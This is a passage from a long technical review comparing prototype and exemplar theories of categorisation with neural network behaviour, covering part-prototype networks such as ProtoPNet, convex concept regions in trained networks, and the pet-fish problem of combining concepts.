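The prototype model misclassifies the exception at every sensitivity. The exemplar model also misclassifies it at low sensitivity, because the word resembles so many members of B, but classifies it correctly when sensitivity is high enough to distinguish the words. A learner who stores only exemplars throughout and gradually gets better at distinguishing them would therefore appear to start with prototypes.

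Hutchinson, Little and Osth (2026), in *Recency is sufficient for reconciling categorisation and memory*, use this point to dispute a more recent claim. In 2024, Devraj and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second group, who saw each word often at first and then more and more rarely. In that group the exemplar model's advantage shrank over time instead of growing, and Devraj's team concluded that people rely more on prototypes when old exemplars are no longer useful. Hutchinson and colleagues split the results by type of word and found that the exceptions accounted for most of the change. As people forgot the exceptions, the exemplar model lost the advantage it had from being able to explain correct answers to them.

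They then added forgetting to the exemplar model by multiplying the strength of each memory by t^(−β), where t is the number of trials since the person last saw the word. With β = 0.7, a word seen ten trials ago counts a fifth as much as one seen on the previous trial. With the same parameter values, the model reproduced the rising trend in one group and the falling trend in the other. A model that mixed prototypes and exemplars fitted the data no better despite having more parameters. Hutchinson and colleagues prefer the exemplar account because it is simpler, but say the data cannot rule out the mixture.

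The direction of the shift also varies between experiments. In *Linking Subclinical Autistic Traits and Perceptual Category Learning* (2025), a mixed model gave prototypes and exemplars nearly equal weight at first, then gave prototypes less weight as training continued. *Prototype or Exemplar Representations in the 5/5 Category Learning Task* reports that the use of prototypes increased with training when category members resembled each other more closely, and that people who used prototypes learned better.

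### Memorisers that seem to learn classes first

Research on language models faces the same difficulty. In 2026, Jasper Jian and Christopher Manning tracked which words GPT-2, an early language model, predicted after different verbs as it was trained. Its predictions began to differ between verbs of giving, such as "give" and "sell", and verbs of motion, such as "go" and "walk", about 50 training steps before they differed between verbs within each class. Jian and Manning concluded that the model learned the abstract classes before the peculiarities of individual verbs.

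Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, tested that inference on simulated learners that had no way to represent a class. Each learner estimated which words follow a verb only from its own observations of that verb:

P(word | verb) = (count + k) / (n + kV)

Here n is the number of observations of the verb, V is the vocabulary size (1,000 words), and k is a number added to every count. A small k makes the learner sensitive to single observations. The first observation multiplies the observed word's estimated probability by about 11 when k = 0.1, but only by about 2 when k = 1.

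With k = 0.1, differences between individual verbs appeared first in 98% of simulations. With k = 1, differences between the classes appeared first in 70% and differences between individual verbs in 17%. A class difference counts as soon as enough verbs are reliably closer to their own class than to the other, however small the distances, while differences within a class have to reach a fixed size. With k = 1, the memoriser keeps all the distances small for a long time, so it usually passes the class test first.

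Researchers therefore can't tell from the order of the two events whether GPT-2 learns abstractions first. Houghton and Kapatsinski leave that question open, and the simulations don't show that GPT-2 memorises. To infer a theory from behaviour, a researcher has to check that the rival theory predicts different behaviour at every plausible setting of its parameters. In these simulations, the rival theory predicted the same behaviour at some plausible settings.

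### Rules and similarity in networks

Psychologists also distinguish categorizing by similarity to exemplars from categorizing by rules. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, adapted a psychological test of this distinction for neural networks. Suppose a learner sees a green diamond called a "dax" and a purple diamond called a "fep", and then has to name a green circle. The two examples differ only in colour, so the answer should be "dax". If the learner has also seen a purple circle called a "fep", a rule based on colour still gives "dax", but the green circle now shares its shape with a fep. If each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.3, an exemplar model's probability of "dax" drops from 77% (0.3/0.39) to 43% (0.3/0.69).

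Dasgupta and colleagues measure reliance on exemplars by this drop in accuracy. They trained a small network to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones and used the word "film" as the irrelevant feature. Accuracy on the held-out combination was 84% when the network had never seen a review containing "film", and 30.1% when it had seen such reviews with only one of the two verdicts. They also trained a network to tell men from women in photographs of faces, and it recognised 60% of blond men as men. When they removed the blond women from the training data, the trained network recognised 75%.

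These networks used features that a simple rule would ignore, but that does not show that they compared anything with stored examples, because the test measures only how many features affect the answer. In the generalized context model, a learner who pays attention only to colour ignores the purple circle's shape, and so passes the test for rules while storing every example. Conversely, a network can depend on both colour and shape through its weights without keeping any of the training photographs.

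*Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to testing storage. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can learn from examples through training, which changes its weights, or from examples in its prompt, which it can look up while it answers. In small transformers trained on artificial data, Chan and colleagues found that generalisation from the weights followed the rule completely. When the examples were in the prompt, the networks chose equally between the two labels, as their exemplar model predicts.

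This result depended on the model's size and training. A language model with 70 billion weights partly followed rules when it learned from a prompt, one with 7 billion did so less, and one with 1 billion behaved almost exactly like an exemplar model. A small transformer also learned to follow rules from the prompt when its training problems required them. Chan and colleagues suggest that large models learn to do this from rule-like patterns in language.

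In *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models*, Jagadish, Coda-Forno and colleagues (2024) later trained a small transformer on thousands of realistic sorting problems written by the language model Claude 2, such as telling healthy foods from unhealthy ones by their sodium, fat and protein. On Smith and Minda's task, the transformer's answers shifted towards those the exemplar model predicts, as people's do, but much sooner. A similar transformer trained on problems with flat boundaries showed no reliable shift, and Claude 2's answers fitted the exemplar model completely after the second block of trials. These comparisons use the same two models and the same exceptions as the human studies, so they too may reflect better discrimination rather than a new kind of representation.

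### What a network's internals add

In experiments on natural categories such as birds, researchers don't know which examples a participant has seen. Battleday and colleagues had to use 1,000 photographs per category in place of a lifetime of memories, and features from a network in place of the ones people use. With a network, researchers can record every training example, read the activations directly, save the weights at any stage, and change one of these while holding the rest fixed. They can also delete one example from a prompt and rerun the model to see whether the answer depended on it, which they can't do with a person's memories. Brain scans give only indirect evidence of what people store. Zubek and Kuncheva describe a 2016 study in which typical members of a category produced the most similar patterns of brain activity, except in one region, where the least typical members did.

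Even complete access to a network may not settle which theory describes it. Dasgupta and colleagues cite work that treats trained networks as a form of kernel regression, in which the output is a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples. If that description holds for a network, its weights and a set of stored examples are two ways of writing the same function. Houghton and Kapatsinski raise a related doubt about looking for a verb class and its members separately. Part of what a network learns about "give" is the pattern of words that "give" shares with "sell" but not "go", so its knowledge of the class may be part of its knowledge of the verb.

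## Part-prototype networks between prototypes and exemplars

In most networks, any summaries or stored examples are hidden in the weights. A part-prototype network has a layer made up of its reference points, so we can list them and trace each one to its source. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet, in *This Looks Like That* and tested it on the bird photographs in CUB. They call the reference points prototypes. For much of the training, the name fits the psychologists' sense of the word, but a later step replaces each reference point with a piece of a single training photograph, which is much more like an exemplar.

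### From a photograph to a species

An ordinary image network turns a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into a grid of 7 × 7 cells, each with a list of 128, 256 or 512 activations. Chen and colleagues call these cells patches, because each is supposed to describe one patch of the photograph. ProtoPNet also has ten prototype vectors for each of the 200 species, and each vector is as long as a patch's list of activations. If d is the distance between a patch and a prototype vector, their similarity is

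similarity = log [(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)]

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The network calculates this for all 49 patches and keeps only the highest value. In one example, the photograph shows a clay-coloured sparrow. Its best match with a prototype vector for that species' head scores 3.954, and its best match with one for the head of a Brewer's sparrow scores 1.447. If we ignore ε, these scores correspond to distances of 0.14 and 0.55.

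For each species, a final layer computes a weighted sum of the 2,000 similarities. After training, a vector has a positive weight for its own species and a weight near zero for most others. The network then converts the sums into probabilities by exponentiating them, which undoes the logarithm. If the weights were exactly 1 for a species' own vectors and 0 for all others, the probability of that species would be proportional to the product of (d² + 1)/(d² + ε) over its ten vectors. The clay-coloured head would multiply the support for its species by 52, and the Brewer's head would multiply the support for its own by about 4.

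Medin and Schaffer's context model also multiplies the similarities on individual features, but one severe mismatch can bring the overall similarity close to zero. In ProtoPNet, a bad match multiplies the support for a class by about 1, which leaves it almost unchanged. A sparrow whose wing is hidden therefore gets less support than it would with the wing visible, but it is not ruled out, much as a missing attribute adds nothing to a family resemblance score.

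ProtoPNet identified the correct species in 76% to 80% of cropped photographs, depending on the underlying image network. It was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same network without prototype vectors, and in two cases it was more accurate.

### Drawn towards some patches and away from others

The first stage of training adjusts the image network and the prototype vectors together. It reduces the classification error plus two further costs, each multiplied by a constant. For n training photographs, with z standing for a patch and p for a prototype vector, the costs are

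Cluster cost = (1/n) Σᵢ min ‖z − p‖², over the patches of photograph i and the vectors of its own species

Separation cost = −(1/n) Σᵢ min ‖z − p‖², over the patches of photograph i and the vectors of all other species

The cluster cost is low when every photograph has at least one patch close to at least one vector of its species. If we hold fixed the activations and the pairing of each photograph's closest patch and vector, the cluster cost alone would move each vector to the average of its paired patches, which is the point with the smallest sum of squared distances to them. At this stage a prototype vector need not match any real patch. The cluster cost pulls it towards a summary of its paired patches, while the classification error and the separation cost pull it away from their exact average.

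With ten vectors per species, ProtoPNet falls between pure prototype and pure exemplar models. One vector could represent the red body of a male cardinal and another the brown body of a female, since each photograph needs only one close match.

### The projection step

In the second stage, which Chen and colleagues call projection, each prototype vector moves to the nearest patch from any training photograph of its own species:

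p ← the training patch z of the same species with the smallest ‖z − p‖

A third stage then readjusts the weights of the final layer. Projecting a vector onto a training patch makes it possible to show people what the vector stands for, because the patch comes from a photograph. Without projection, the vector is a point in activation space with no corresponding picture.

Suppose that activations are single numbers and a prototype vector has settled at 3, the average of patches at 1, 2 and 6. Projection moves the vector to the nearest patch, which is at 2. From then on, the network compares new photographs with that one patch, as it would with an exemplar. But the average summarized all three patches, so the patches at 1 and 6 helped to select the one at 2, although the network no longer uses them.

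Chen and colleagues prove that projection leaves some predictions unchanged. Their theorem covers photographs that the network classified correctly beforehand. It assumes that every species has the same number of vectors, m, that the final weights are 1 and 0, and that each vector's closest patch in the photograph stays the same. The vectors must also move only a little, by an amount that depends on a number δ between 0 and 1. The total for the right species can then fall by at most

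Δ = m log [(1 + δ)(2 − δ)]

and the total for any other species can rise by at most Δ. If the right species leads by at least 2Δ, it still wins.

With ten vectors and δ = 0.1, a vector may move by at most about 5% of its distance to the closest patch, and the lead must be at least 14.7. If all ten pairs of vectors differed as much as the two sparrow heads do, the lead would be 25, which is enough. But no choice of δ brings the required lead below 13.9, so the theorem gives no guarantee for closer decisions, however little the vectors move. The first projection also takes place while the weights for other species are −0.5 rather than 0. Where the theorem applies, the network gives the same answer whether its reference points are summaries or stored patches, so we can't tell from its answers alone which it uses.

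ProtoPNet stores far less than people do according to exemplar theory. CUB has 5,994 training photographs, or about 30 per species. Each photograph has 49 patches, so there are roughly 1,500 patches per species, of which ProtoPNet keeps ten. The patches it keeps are also near the centre of a cluster, whereas people in Smith and Minda's experiment eventually learned the exceptions too.

### What fits neither theory

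ProtoPNet stores parts rather than the whole cases that exemplar theory requires. The ten vectors for a species may come from ten different birds, and the network finds the best match for each vector separately. A bird with the head of one sparrow species and the wing of another would therefore raise the scores of both species, and the final sum would not reflect that the two parts don't belong together.

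That argument assumes that a patch's activations describe only one part of the bird. In *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) point out that in most of the image networks used for these designs, every patch's activations depend on every pixel of the photograph. Even in the most local one, they depend on about 70% of the pixels on average. A vector displayed as a head may thus also carry information about the wing or the branch, which would make it closer to a memory of the whole bird than the display suggests. Carmichael and colleagues built PixPNet, a version in which each patch's activations can depend only on a limited area of the photograph.

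The separation cost is hard to reconcile with the idea that each vector summarizes what is typical of a species. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the chipping sparrow and the field sparrow, whose wings are almost the same. A vector for the chipping sparrow's wing has to match that wing but not the field sparrow's. Prototype theory allows some preference for distinctive features, but a wing is typical of a sparrow species even if it doesn't help to tell that species from another. When Huang and colleagues let each vector count only towards its own species, the average number of similar vectors in other species rose from 6.2 to 11.8 in one network.

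Training also shapes the distances. Psychologists who test exemplar models usually obtain similarities from one task and use them to predict how people sort things in another. In ProtoPNet, the space is trained to give the right labels, so closeness to a prototype vector is not independent evidence that two patches look alike. In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) trained TesNet, a variant that compares vectors by their angle, on seven groups of cats, dogs and their relatives, with a single prototype vector for each group. The patches it matched had very little in common with the prototypes, but it was still right about 88% of the time, because a photograph only has to be closer to the right vector than to the other six.

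### Variants on either side

Some later networks keep their prototypes as summaries and don't tie them to particular training examples. Carmichael and colleagues list four that omit projection, including one by Huang and colleagues, and say that the usual reason is accuracy. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) surveys other designs that give each prototype vector a spread as well as a position, so a part that varies in appearance can match over a wider range than a uniform one.

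An earlier network by Oscar Li and colleagues, including Chen, is the closest to what psychologists mean by a prototype. Each of its prototype vectors represents a whole image, and a second network, called a decoder, turns the vector into a picture, which need not match any training image. Narayanan and Bergen (2024), in *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences*, say that the network was competitive with an ordinary one at recognising handwritten digits, but that its pictures may not look like anything that could really occur. Chen and colleagues say that they use real patches because the decoder fails to produce realistic pictures for natural photographs.

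The Bayesian Case Model, which Been Kim, Cynthia Rudin and Julie Shah published in 2014, is closer to exemplar theory. It groups data into clusters and represents each cluster by one real member and the cluster's most important features. Unlike ProtoPNet, it keeps whole members, and its lists of important features work a little like the attention weights in exemplar models. But it keeps only one member per cluster, which is more like storing a best example than remembering many cases.

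ProtoPool also stores patches, but lets species share them. On CUB it had about 200 prototype vectors, compared with 2,000 for ProtoPNet. A vector for a striped wing can count towards every species with such a wing, so it resembles an attribute in a bottleneck model more than a remembered member of any one species. PIP-Net has no prototype vectors, so there is nothing to project. It treats each number in a patch's list of activations as the score for one "prototype" (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025, *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*). In psychological terms, these "prototypes" are features that PIP-Net has learned.

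In ST-ProtoPNet, half of the vectors lie close to the boundary between classes and half lie far from it. Those near the boundary play the same role as the borderline examples in a support vector machine, and this role fits neither the prototype theory nor the exemplar theory of concepts.

### Whether people see the same similarity

An explanation from ProtoPNet shows a region of the new photograph next to a training patch and implies that the two look alike. People may see no likeness, or may see a different one from the one the network used. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, describe a case in which ProtoPNet matched a training patch from a spotted catbird, which is green, with a patch of a different colour. To find out why, they altered the colour, contrast, saturation, shape or texture of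 the new photograph and measured how much the similarity score fell. Texture, contrast and shape mattered for this match, but colour did not. A person who saw only the two patches would probably have expected the network to respond to green.

In 2021, Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues tested the match by making small changes to photographs. Schlinge and colleagues report that ProtoPNet had trouble with compressed images and with images deliberately altered to mislead it. According to Huang and colleagues, a slight disturbance can make a prototype vector match a completely different part of the bird. Hoffmann and colleagues meant their findings as a warning about such networks, not as a case against using them.

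HIVE, a 2022 study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, asked people to rate the similarity between prototypes and the regions matched with them. Davoodi and colleagues object that people use fine-grained rating scales differently, and that HIVE covered only two part-prototype networks and one dataset. In their own study, crowd workers saw two matches at a time and picked the one whose regions were closer in meaning, or picked both or neither. The workers accepted 40% of ProtoPNet's matches and 43% of TesNet's, the best result among seven methods. Davoodi and colleagues say this agrees with the findings of HIVE and Hoffmann's team.

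In the same study, crowd workers saw the ten closest matches for a photograph and guessed which class the network had chosen. They were right in 96% of cases for ProtoPNet and 49% for ProtoPool. The ProtoPNet result seems to favour part-prototype networks, but the display also gave a class number and a confidence level for each match. People could have guessed ProtoPNet's choice by counting how often each class number appeared, without looking at the pictures. Counting would have worked less well for ProtoPool, because each of its vectors belongs to several classes.

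Huang and colleagues used the body parts marked on the CUB photographs instead of human judges. They drew a box of 72 × 72 pixels around the place where a prototype vector matched best. The consistency score is the percentage of vectors whose box contains the same body part in at least 80% of the test photographs of their species. ProtoPNet scored between 15 and 32, depending on the image network. The stability score is the percentage of cases in which the box still contains the same parts after random noise is added. ProtoPNet scored between 54 and 60 on this measure.

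If a vector matches the head in one photograph and the belly in the next, it doesn't represent a typical part in any ordinary sense. But the box only shows where the highest similarity occurs in the grid. Since a patch's activations can depend on the whole photograph, a vector could respond to the head every time even though the box moves. Huang and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by training the later layers to preserve the layout of the earlier ones. With that change and the restriction of each vector to its own species, their network scored between 57 and 72 for consistency and was more accurate than ProtoPNet. It is one of the networks that skip projection, so consistent parts don't seem to require stored patches.

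### How many comparisons a decision depends on

ProtoPNet explains a decision by listing the prototype vectors with the highest similarities, usually ten. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, asked whether such a list guarantees the decision. In their example, a network with five prototype vectors tells emperor penguins from royal penguins. If a₁ to a₅ are the similarities, the totals are

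emperor = 10a₁ + 10a₂ + 7a₃

royal = 5a₃ + 10a₄ + 15a₅

A bird with similarities (1, 3, 1, 8, 2) has totals of 47 for the emperor penguin and 115 for the royal penguin, so the network classifies it as a royal. Its highest similarity is a₄, which represents a royal penguin's beak, and an explanation limited to one vector would show only that. A bird with similarities (6, 7, 1, 8, 2) would get the same explanation, but its totals are 137 and 115, so the network would classify it as an emperor.

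Soria and colleagues therefore added vectors to the list in order of similarity until the decision was certain, meaning that it would stay the same whatever values the remaining similarities took between zero and the lowest one on the list. For CUB, the list needed 239 vectors on average, with an average of 217 for correct decisions and 352 for wrong ones.

Davoodi and colleagues, by contrast, found that most of ProtoPNet's decisions stayed the same when they kept only the ten highest similarities. The two results are compatible. In the penguin example, if we keep only the beak and set the other similarities to zero, the royal penguin still wins by 80 to 0, even though the beak alone doesn't guarantee a win. The guarantee also has to cover combinations of similarities that perhaps no photograph of a bird would produce, so fewer than 239 comparisons may matter in practice.

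In *Beyond L2*, Soria and colleagues trained several network designs on CUB and repeated the count. The table shows their results alongside the crowd workers' results and the consistency scores. Each of the three studies trained its own networks, and the crowd workers also judged cars and other animals, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Network | Matches that people accepted | Consistency score | Vectors needed to guarantee a decision |
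|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 40% | 15–32 | 314 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 35% | 40–61 | Not tested |
| ProtoPool | 32% | 32–49 | 67 |
| TesNet | 43% | 47–63 | 58 |
| PIP-Net | Not tested | Not tested | 18 |

PIP-Net needs the fewest prototypes because most of its final weights are zero and none are negative. ProtoPool's 67 prototypes are still about 30% of its shared pool. Relying on hundreds of comparisons fits exemplar theory, but it makes a network's decisions hard to explain, because 314 pairs of patches are too many for a person to look through. Schlinge and colleagues collected 22 measures for evaluating these networks. They apply the measures of prototype quality only to the five most active prototypes for each photograph, because users normally see only a few.

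### The designers' replies

Chen and colleagues had already noticed that some vectors match background instead of birds. The training patches nearest to such a vector usually come from several species, which lets the researchers identify these vectors automatically and remove them.

Alina Barnett and Chaofan Chen, two of ProtoPNet's designers, later worked with Jon Donnelly on Deformable ProtoPNet. Each prototype consists of several smaller pieces that can shift relative to one another, so it can match a bird in a different pose. Its consistency scores are much higher than ProtoPNet's, but the crowd workers accepted fewer of its matches.

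Chiyu Ma and colleagues, including Chen and Rudin, show several training patches for each prototype instead of one. If the patches share a texture but differ in colour, a reader can work out that colour doesn't matter, which would have helped with the catbird. The display then looks like a set of exemplars, whether or not the network compares new photographs with each of them.

The original claim for ProtoPNet was also more modest than its vocabulary suggests. Chen and colleagues wanted a network whose reasoning agrees with "the way humans describe their own thinking", and they compared it to how ornithologists and doctors explain a difficult identification. People usually can't state the rule they use to sort things, so a network could resemble an ornithologist's explanation without resembling how the ornithologist recognised the bird.

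## Convex regions and the combining of concepts

A prototype or an exemplar is a point, and sorting things with it requires a rule for how far the concept extends around it. In the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces, a concept is a region, and the regions that ordinary words stand for are convex, so anything between two members is also a member. Researchers have now measured how convex the regions inside neural networks are. One simple way to combine two concepts is to take the overlap of their regions. People combine concepts constantly, so an account of what "pet" and "fish" are should also explain "pet fish".

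### Domains and regions

In *The Geometry and Dynamics of Meaning*, Gärdenfors (2024) builds a conceptual space from quality dimensions such as pitch, temperature and height. Hue, brightness and saturation form one domain, colour, because nothing has a hue without also having some brightness and saturation. A property, such as "red", is a convex region of a single domain. A concept, such as "dog", consists of regions in several domains, including shape, size, sound and smell, with a weight for each domain. For dogs, shape has more weight than smell. The words "roe" and "caviar" both mean fish eggs, but biology has more weight in "roe" and food has more weight in "caviar".

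According to Bechberger and Kühnberger (2021), in *Grounding Psychological Shape Space in Convolutional Neural Networks*, distance within a domain is ordinary straight-line distance, and the distances in the separate domains are then added up. With the weights included, the distance between x and y is

d(x, y) = Σ_D w_D √(Σᵢ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²)

where w_D is the weight of domain D and the inner sum covers the dimensions of that domain. Similarity falls exponentially with distance, as in the generalized context model.

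Gärdenfors's main argument for convexity concerns learning. A teenager understands 50,000 to 60,000 words, and a child often needs only one example to learn a new one. If regions are convex, a child who has heard "red" applied to crimson and to scarlet can apply it to every shade in between. *Spaces in the Brain* adds that convexity is crucial for effective communication. Studies of colour and shape provide some direct evidence. Gärdenfors predicted that no language has a single word for "green or orange", and he cites a study of colour terms by Gerhard Jäger as strong support. For shapes, Bechberger and Kühnberger describe a study in which 62 people rated the similarity of 60 line drawings. In the space built from those ratings, categories whose members look alike, such as birds, occupied small convex regions that did not overlap. This result does not cover the half of the categories whose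 members look quite different from each other.

### Cells around prototypes

Gärdenfors also derives convexity from prototype theory. If each category has one prototype in the space, and each point belongs to the category with the nearest prototype, the categories divide the space into cells, a division called a Voronoi tessellation. The boundary between any two prototypes is flat, as it is for a difference of means, and a category's cell consists of the points on its own side of all its boundaries with other categories. If two points lie on the same side of a flat boundary, so does the line between them, so every cell is convex. In Gärdenfors's model of learning, a child averages the few examples heard so far into a prototype for each word, and the prototypes then divide up the whole space.

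A convex region need not have a prototype. A concept activation vector with a threshold divides activation space into two convex halves, neither of which has a centre. A direction therefore meets Gärdenfors's criterion of convexity. A concept whose region is in several separate pieces does not meet it. "Striped" is such a concept in the example of the four animals, because the midpoint between tiger and zebra lies outside its region.

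The derivation also depends on how we measure distance. Suppose size and sweetness are two domains with equal weights, and the prototypes of two fruits are at (0, 0) and (8, 4). If we add the distances in the two domains, the point (5, 0) is 5 from the first prototype and 7 from the second, and the point (1, 8) is 9 from the first and 11 from the second, so both belong to the first fruit. But the point halfway between them, (3, 4), is 7 from the first prototype and 5 from the second, so the first fruit's cell is not convex. Giving each concept its own weights can also make cells non-convex. Prototype theory thus supports convexity much better for properties, which stay within one domain, than for concepts such as "apple".

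### Convexity in trained networks

In *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) tested whether networks also form convex regions. They used two scores, both based on pairs of inputs that the network assigns to the same class.

For Euclidean convexity, they marked ten evenly spaced points on the straight line between the two inputs' activations at one layer, and ran the rest of the network from each point. The score is the proportion of points that the network assigns to the class. For graph convexity, they linked every input to its ten nearest neighbours in activation space and found the shortest route along these links between the pair. The score is the proportion of inputs along the route that belong to the class. If a route between two poodles passes through four photographs and the network classifies three of them as poodles, the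 score is 0.75. Such a route can stay inside a curved region where a straight line would leave it.

Tětková and colleagues used photographs, readings from wrist-worn motion sensors, recordings of spoken digits, newsgroup posts and images of blood cells, with a different network for each type of data. The networks had first learned from unlabelled data. To get class regions, they trained one linear layer on top of each network and left the rest unchanged. They then compared these regions with those of networks fine-tuned on the labels, where training had also adjusted the earlier layers.

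Euclidean and graph convexity were both well above the level for randomly assigned labels in all five cases, and fine-tuning generally raised them. This is partly due to the design of the networks. The last layer assigns each input to the class with the highest weighted sum, which always gives convex regions, so Euclidean convexity there must be 100%. The earlier layers are more informative because they don't have this guarantee. In the motion-sensor network, Euclidean convexity was already about 80% in the first layer measured. Graph convexity stayed below 100% even in the last layer, possibly because some classes form separate clusters with nothing in between.

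Tětková and colleagues also asked whether classes with more convex regions before fine-tuning are easier to learn. The correlation between convexity before fine-tuning and accuracy afterwards was 0.22 for graph convexity and 0.24 for Euclidean convexity. They call this association strong, but it accounts for about 5% of the variation in accuracy between classes. The supplement to the journal version, *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2025), gives figures for each type of data.

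| Data | Number of classes | Variation in accuracy that graph convexity explains |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1,000 | 7% |
| Motion sensors | 4 | 69% |
| Newsgroup posts | 20 | 12% |
| Spoken digits | 10 | 1% |
| Blood cells | 8 | 18% |

The figure for motion sensors is based on four points, and the one for photographs is by far the most reliable. Jensen (2025) writes in the university's announcement, *Peeking inside AI brains*, that the more convex the regions are, the better the model will learn a specialist task. This is true on average, but convexity predicts little for any particular class.

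Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) found in *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* that convexity also correlates with how closely image networks match human behaviour. But all these regions belong to classes that a final layer has learned to separate, so the results may not hold for a concept such as "striped", which applies to members of many classes.

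### Mixtures of archetypes

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, apply Gärdenfors's idea to DINOv2, an image network trained without labels. DINOv2 divides a picture into patches and computes a list of activations for each. Fel and colleagues first described these activations as sums of a few directions, chosen from a learned dictionary of 32,000. The directions turned out to be more alike than this picture predicts, and neighbouring patches varied smoothly. They therefore propose that each list is a sum of mixtures:

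x = Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢⱼ aᵢⱼ, with zᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ zᵢⱼ = 1 for each i

Each i labels a set of landmarks, called archetypes, and aᵢⱼ is the jth archetype in set i. A patch of fur might combine a mixture of animals that is mostly rabbit, a mixture of colours that is mostly brown and a mixture of textures that is mostly fluffy. Each set works much like one of Gärdenfors's domains. The network's design makes this sum of mixtures plausible, because each attention head outputs a weighted average with weights that add up to 1, and the layer adds the heads' outputs.

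An archetype is a corner of its region, whereas Gärdenfors puts the prototype at the centre. The archetype is closer to a caricature or an ideal than to an average. It also limits how far a concept can be strengthened, which a direction does not. Moving activations towards "rabbit" strengthens the concept until they reach the archetype, and moving them further takes them away from anything the network normally produces.

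Fel and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary. They found that ten archetypes per image were enough to reconstruct the activations at least as well as the dictionary of directions did. They also found that a straight line between two patches' activations soon leaves the area where real activations lie, while a route through neighbouring activations stays close to it. The second result is compatible with a theory of convex regions only because different patches may use different sets of archetypes. A single sum of convex sets is itself convex and should contain the straight line, but a union of several convex regions need not be convex.

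Even if the hypothesis is correct, researchers cannot tell from the activations of one layer which sets produced them. A regular hexagon, for instance, is both the sum of two triangles and the sum of three line segments. Fel and colleagues suggest looking at earlier layers and attention weights to decide between such decompositions.

### Concepts along a curve

Some concepts in language models look more like curves than like regions or directions. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) reports that representations of colour names form a loop in the order of the colour wheel, and that the dates of the year form another loop. In GPT-2, the years from 1900 to 1999 lie along a winding curve in almost perfect order (a rank correlation of 0.97). The technical term for such a curve, or a curved surface, is a manifold.

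An average summarizes a loop poorly, because the mean of all the dates in a year falls somewhere in the middle, where there are no dates. A stretch of the loop, such as "summer", is also not convex in the ordinary sense, because the straight line from June to August leaves the loop. It is convex if we measure along the loop, as the graph score of Tětková and colleagues roughly does.

The curves also affect what models do. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports an experiment that moved activations smoothly between averages, such as the one for "Wednesday". On tasks such as naming a colour from its numerical code, the models' answers changed smoothly and predictably as the activations moved. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) handles curvature by dividing activation space into many small regions, each with its own average and its own few directions of variation,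 so a direction has a meaning only within its region.

### The guppy problem

In 1981, the psychologists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith used combined concepts to challenge prototype theory. A guppy is a poor example of a pet and a poor example of a fish, but a very good example of a pet fish. In the usual mathematics of graded categories, a thing's degree of membership in a combined category is the lower of its degrees in the two separate categories. If a guppy is a pet to degree 0.5 and a fish to degree 0.6, it can be a pet fish only to degree 0.5, but people rate it higher as a pet fish than as a pet or as a fish. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore later argued that concepts can't be prototypes, because the meaning of "pet fish" depends on the meanings of "pet" and "fish", but its prototype can't be derived from their prototypes.

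An invented example shows what the geometric accounts predict. Each animal has two coordinates from 0 to 10. The first measures how closely it lives with people, and the second measures how fish-like its body is. The prototypes of pet and fish are the dog and the trout, and the average animal is at (3, 3). The pet direction runs from the average animal to the dog, and the fish direction from the average animal to the trout. An animal counts as a pet or a fish if its score on the corresponding direction is above 20. The pet region contains the animals with a first coordinate of at least 7, and the fish region contains those with a second coordinate of at least 7.

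| Animal | Pet score | Fish score | Sum of scores | Distance from the average of the two prototypes | In both regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog (9, 1) | 40 | −24 | 16 | 5.7 | No |
| Trout (1, 9) | −24 | 40 | 16 | 5.7 | No |
| Otter (5, 5) | 8 | 8 | 16 | 0 | No |
| Guppy (9, 9) | 24 | 24 | 48 | 5.7 | Yes |

Averaging the prototypes works badly, since it makes the otter the ideal pet fish and ranks the guppy equal with the dog. Intersecting the regions works much better, because the overlap has its own centre at (8.5, 8.5), and the guppy is very close to it despite being far from both original prototypes. Adding the directions also ranks the guppy first.

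Intersection has trouble with other cases. Hampton found in 1988 that people sometimes count a thing as a member of a combined concept but not of one of its parts. They may deny that chess is a sport and still agree that it is a "sport which is a game". The overlap of two regions cannot contain something that lies outside one of them. The overlap can also be empty, as in Otsuka's example of the centaur, which combines human and horse even though nothing is in both regions.

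Adding directions allows cases like chess, because a high score on one concept makes up for a low score on the other. A tame newt at (10, 6.5) has a fish score of only 7, but its total of 42 exceeds the combined threshold of 40. Adding directions would presumably also include many things that people reject.

Hampton replied to Osherson and Smith that people build a new prototype from the two old ones, but more selectively than by averaging. They merge the two lists of properties, keep whatever is necessary for either concept, such as gills, and drop any property of one concept that the other rules out, such as fur. They then judge the guppy against the new list. He also found properties that come from neither list. People say that pet birds live in cages, which is not typical of pets or of birds. They know this from actual pet birds or can work it out, but no arithmetic on two regions or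 two vectors will supply it. An analyst could fit a new vector to photographs of pet fish, but this would be learning a third concept rather than combining two.

### Combining concepts inside networks

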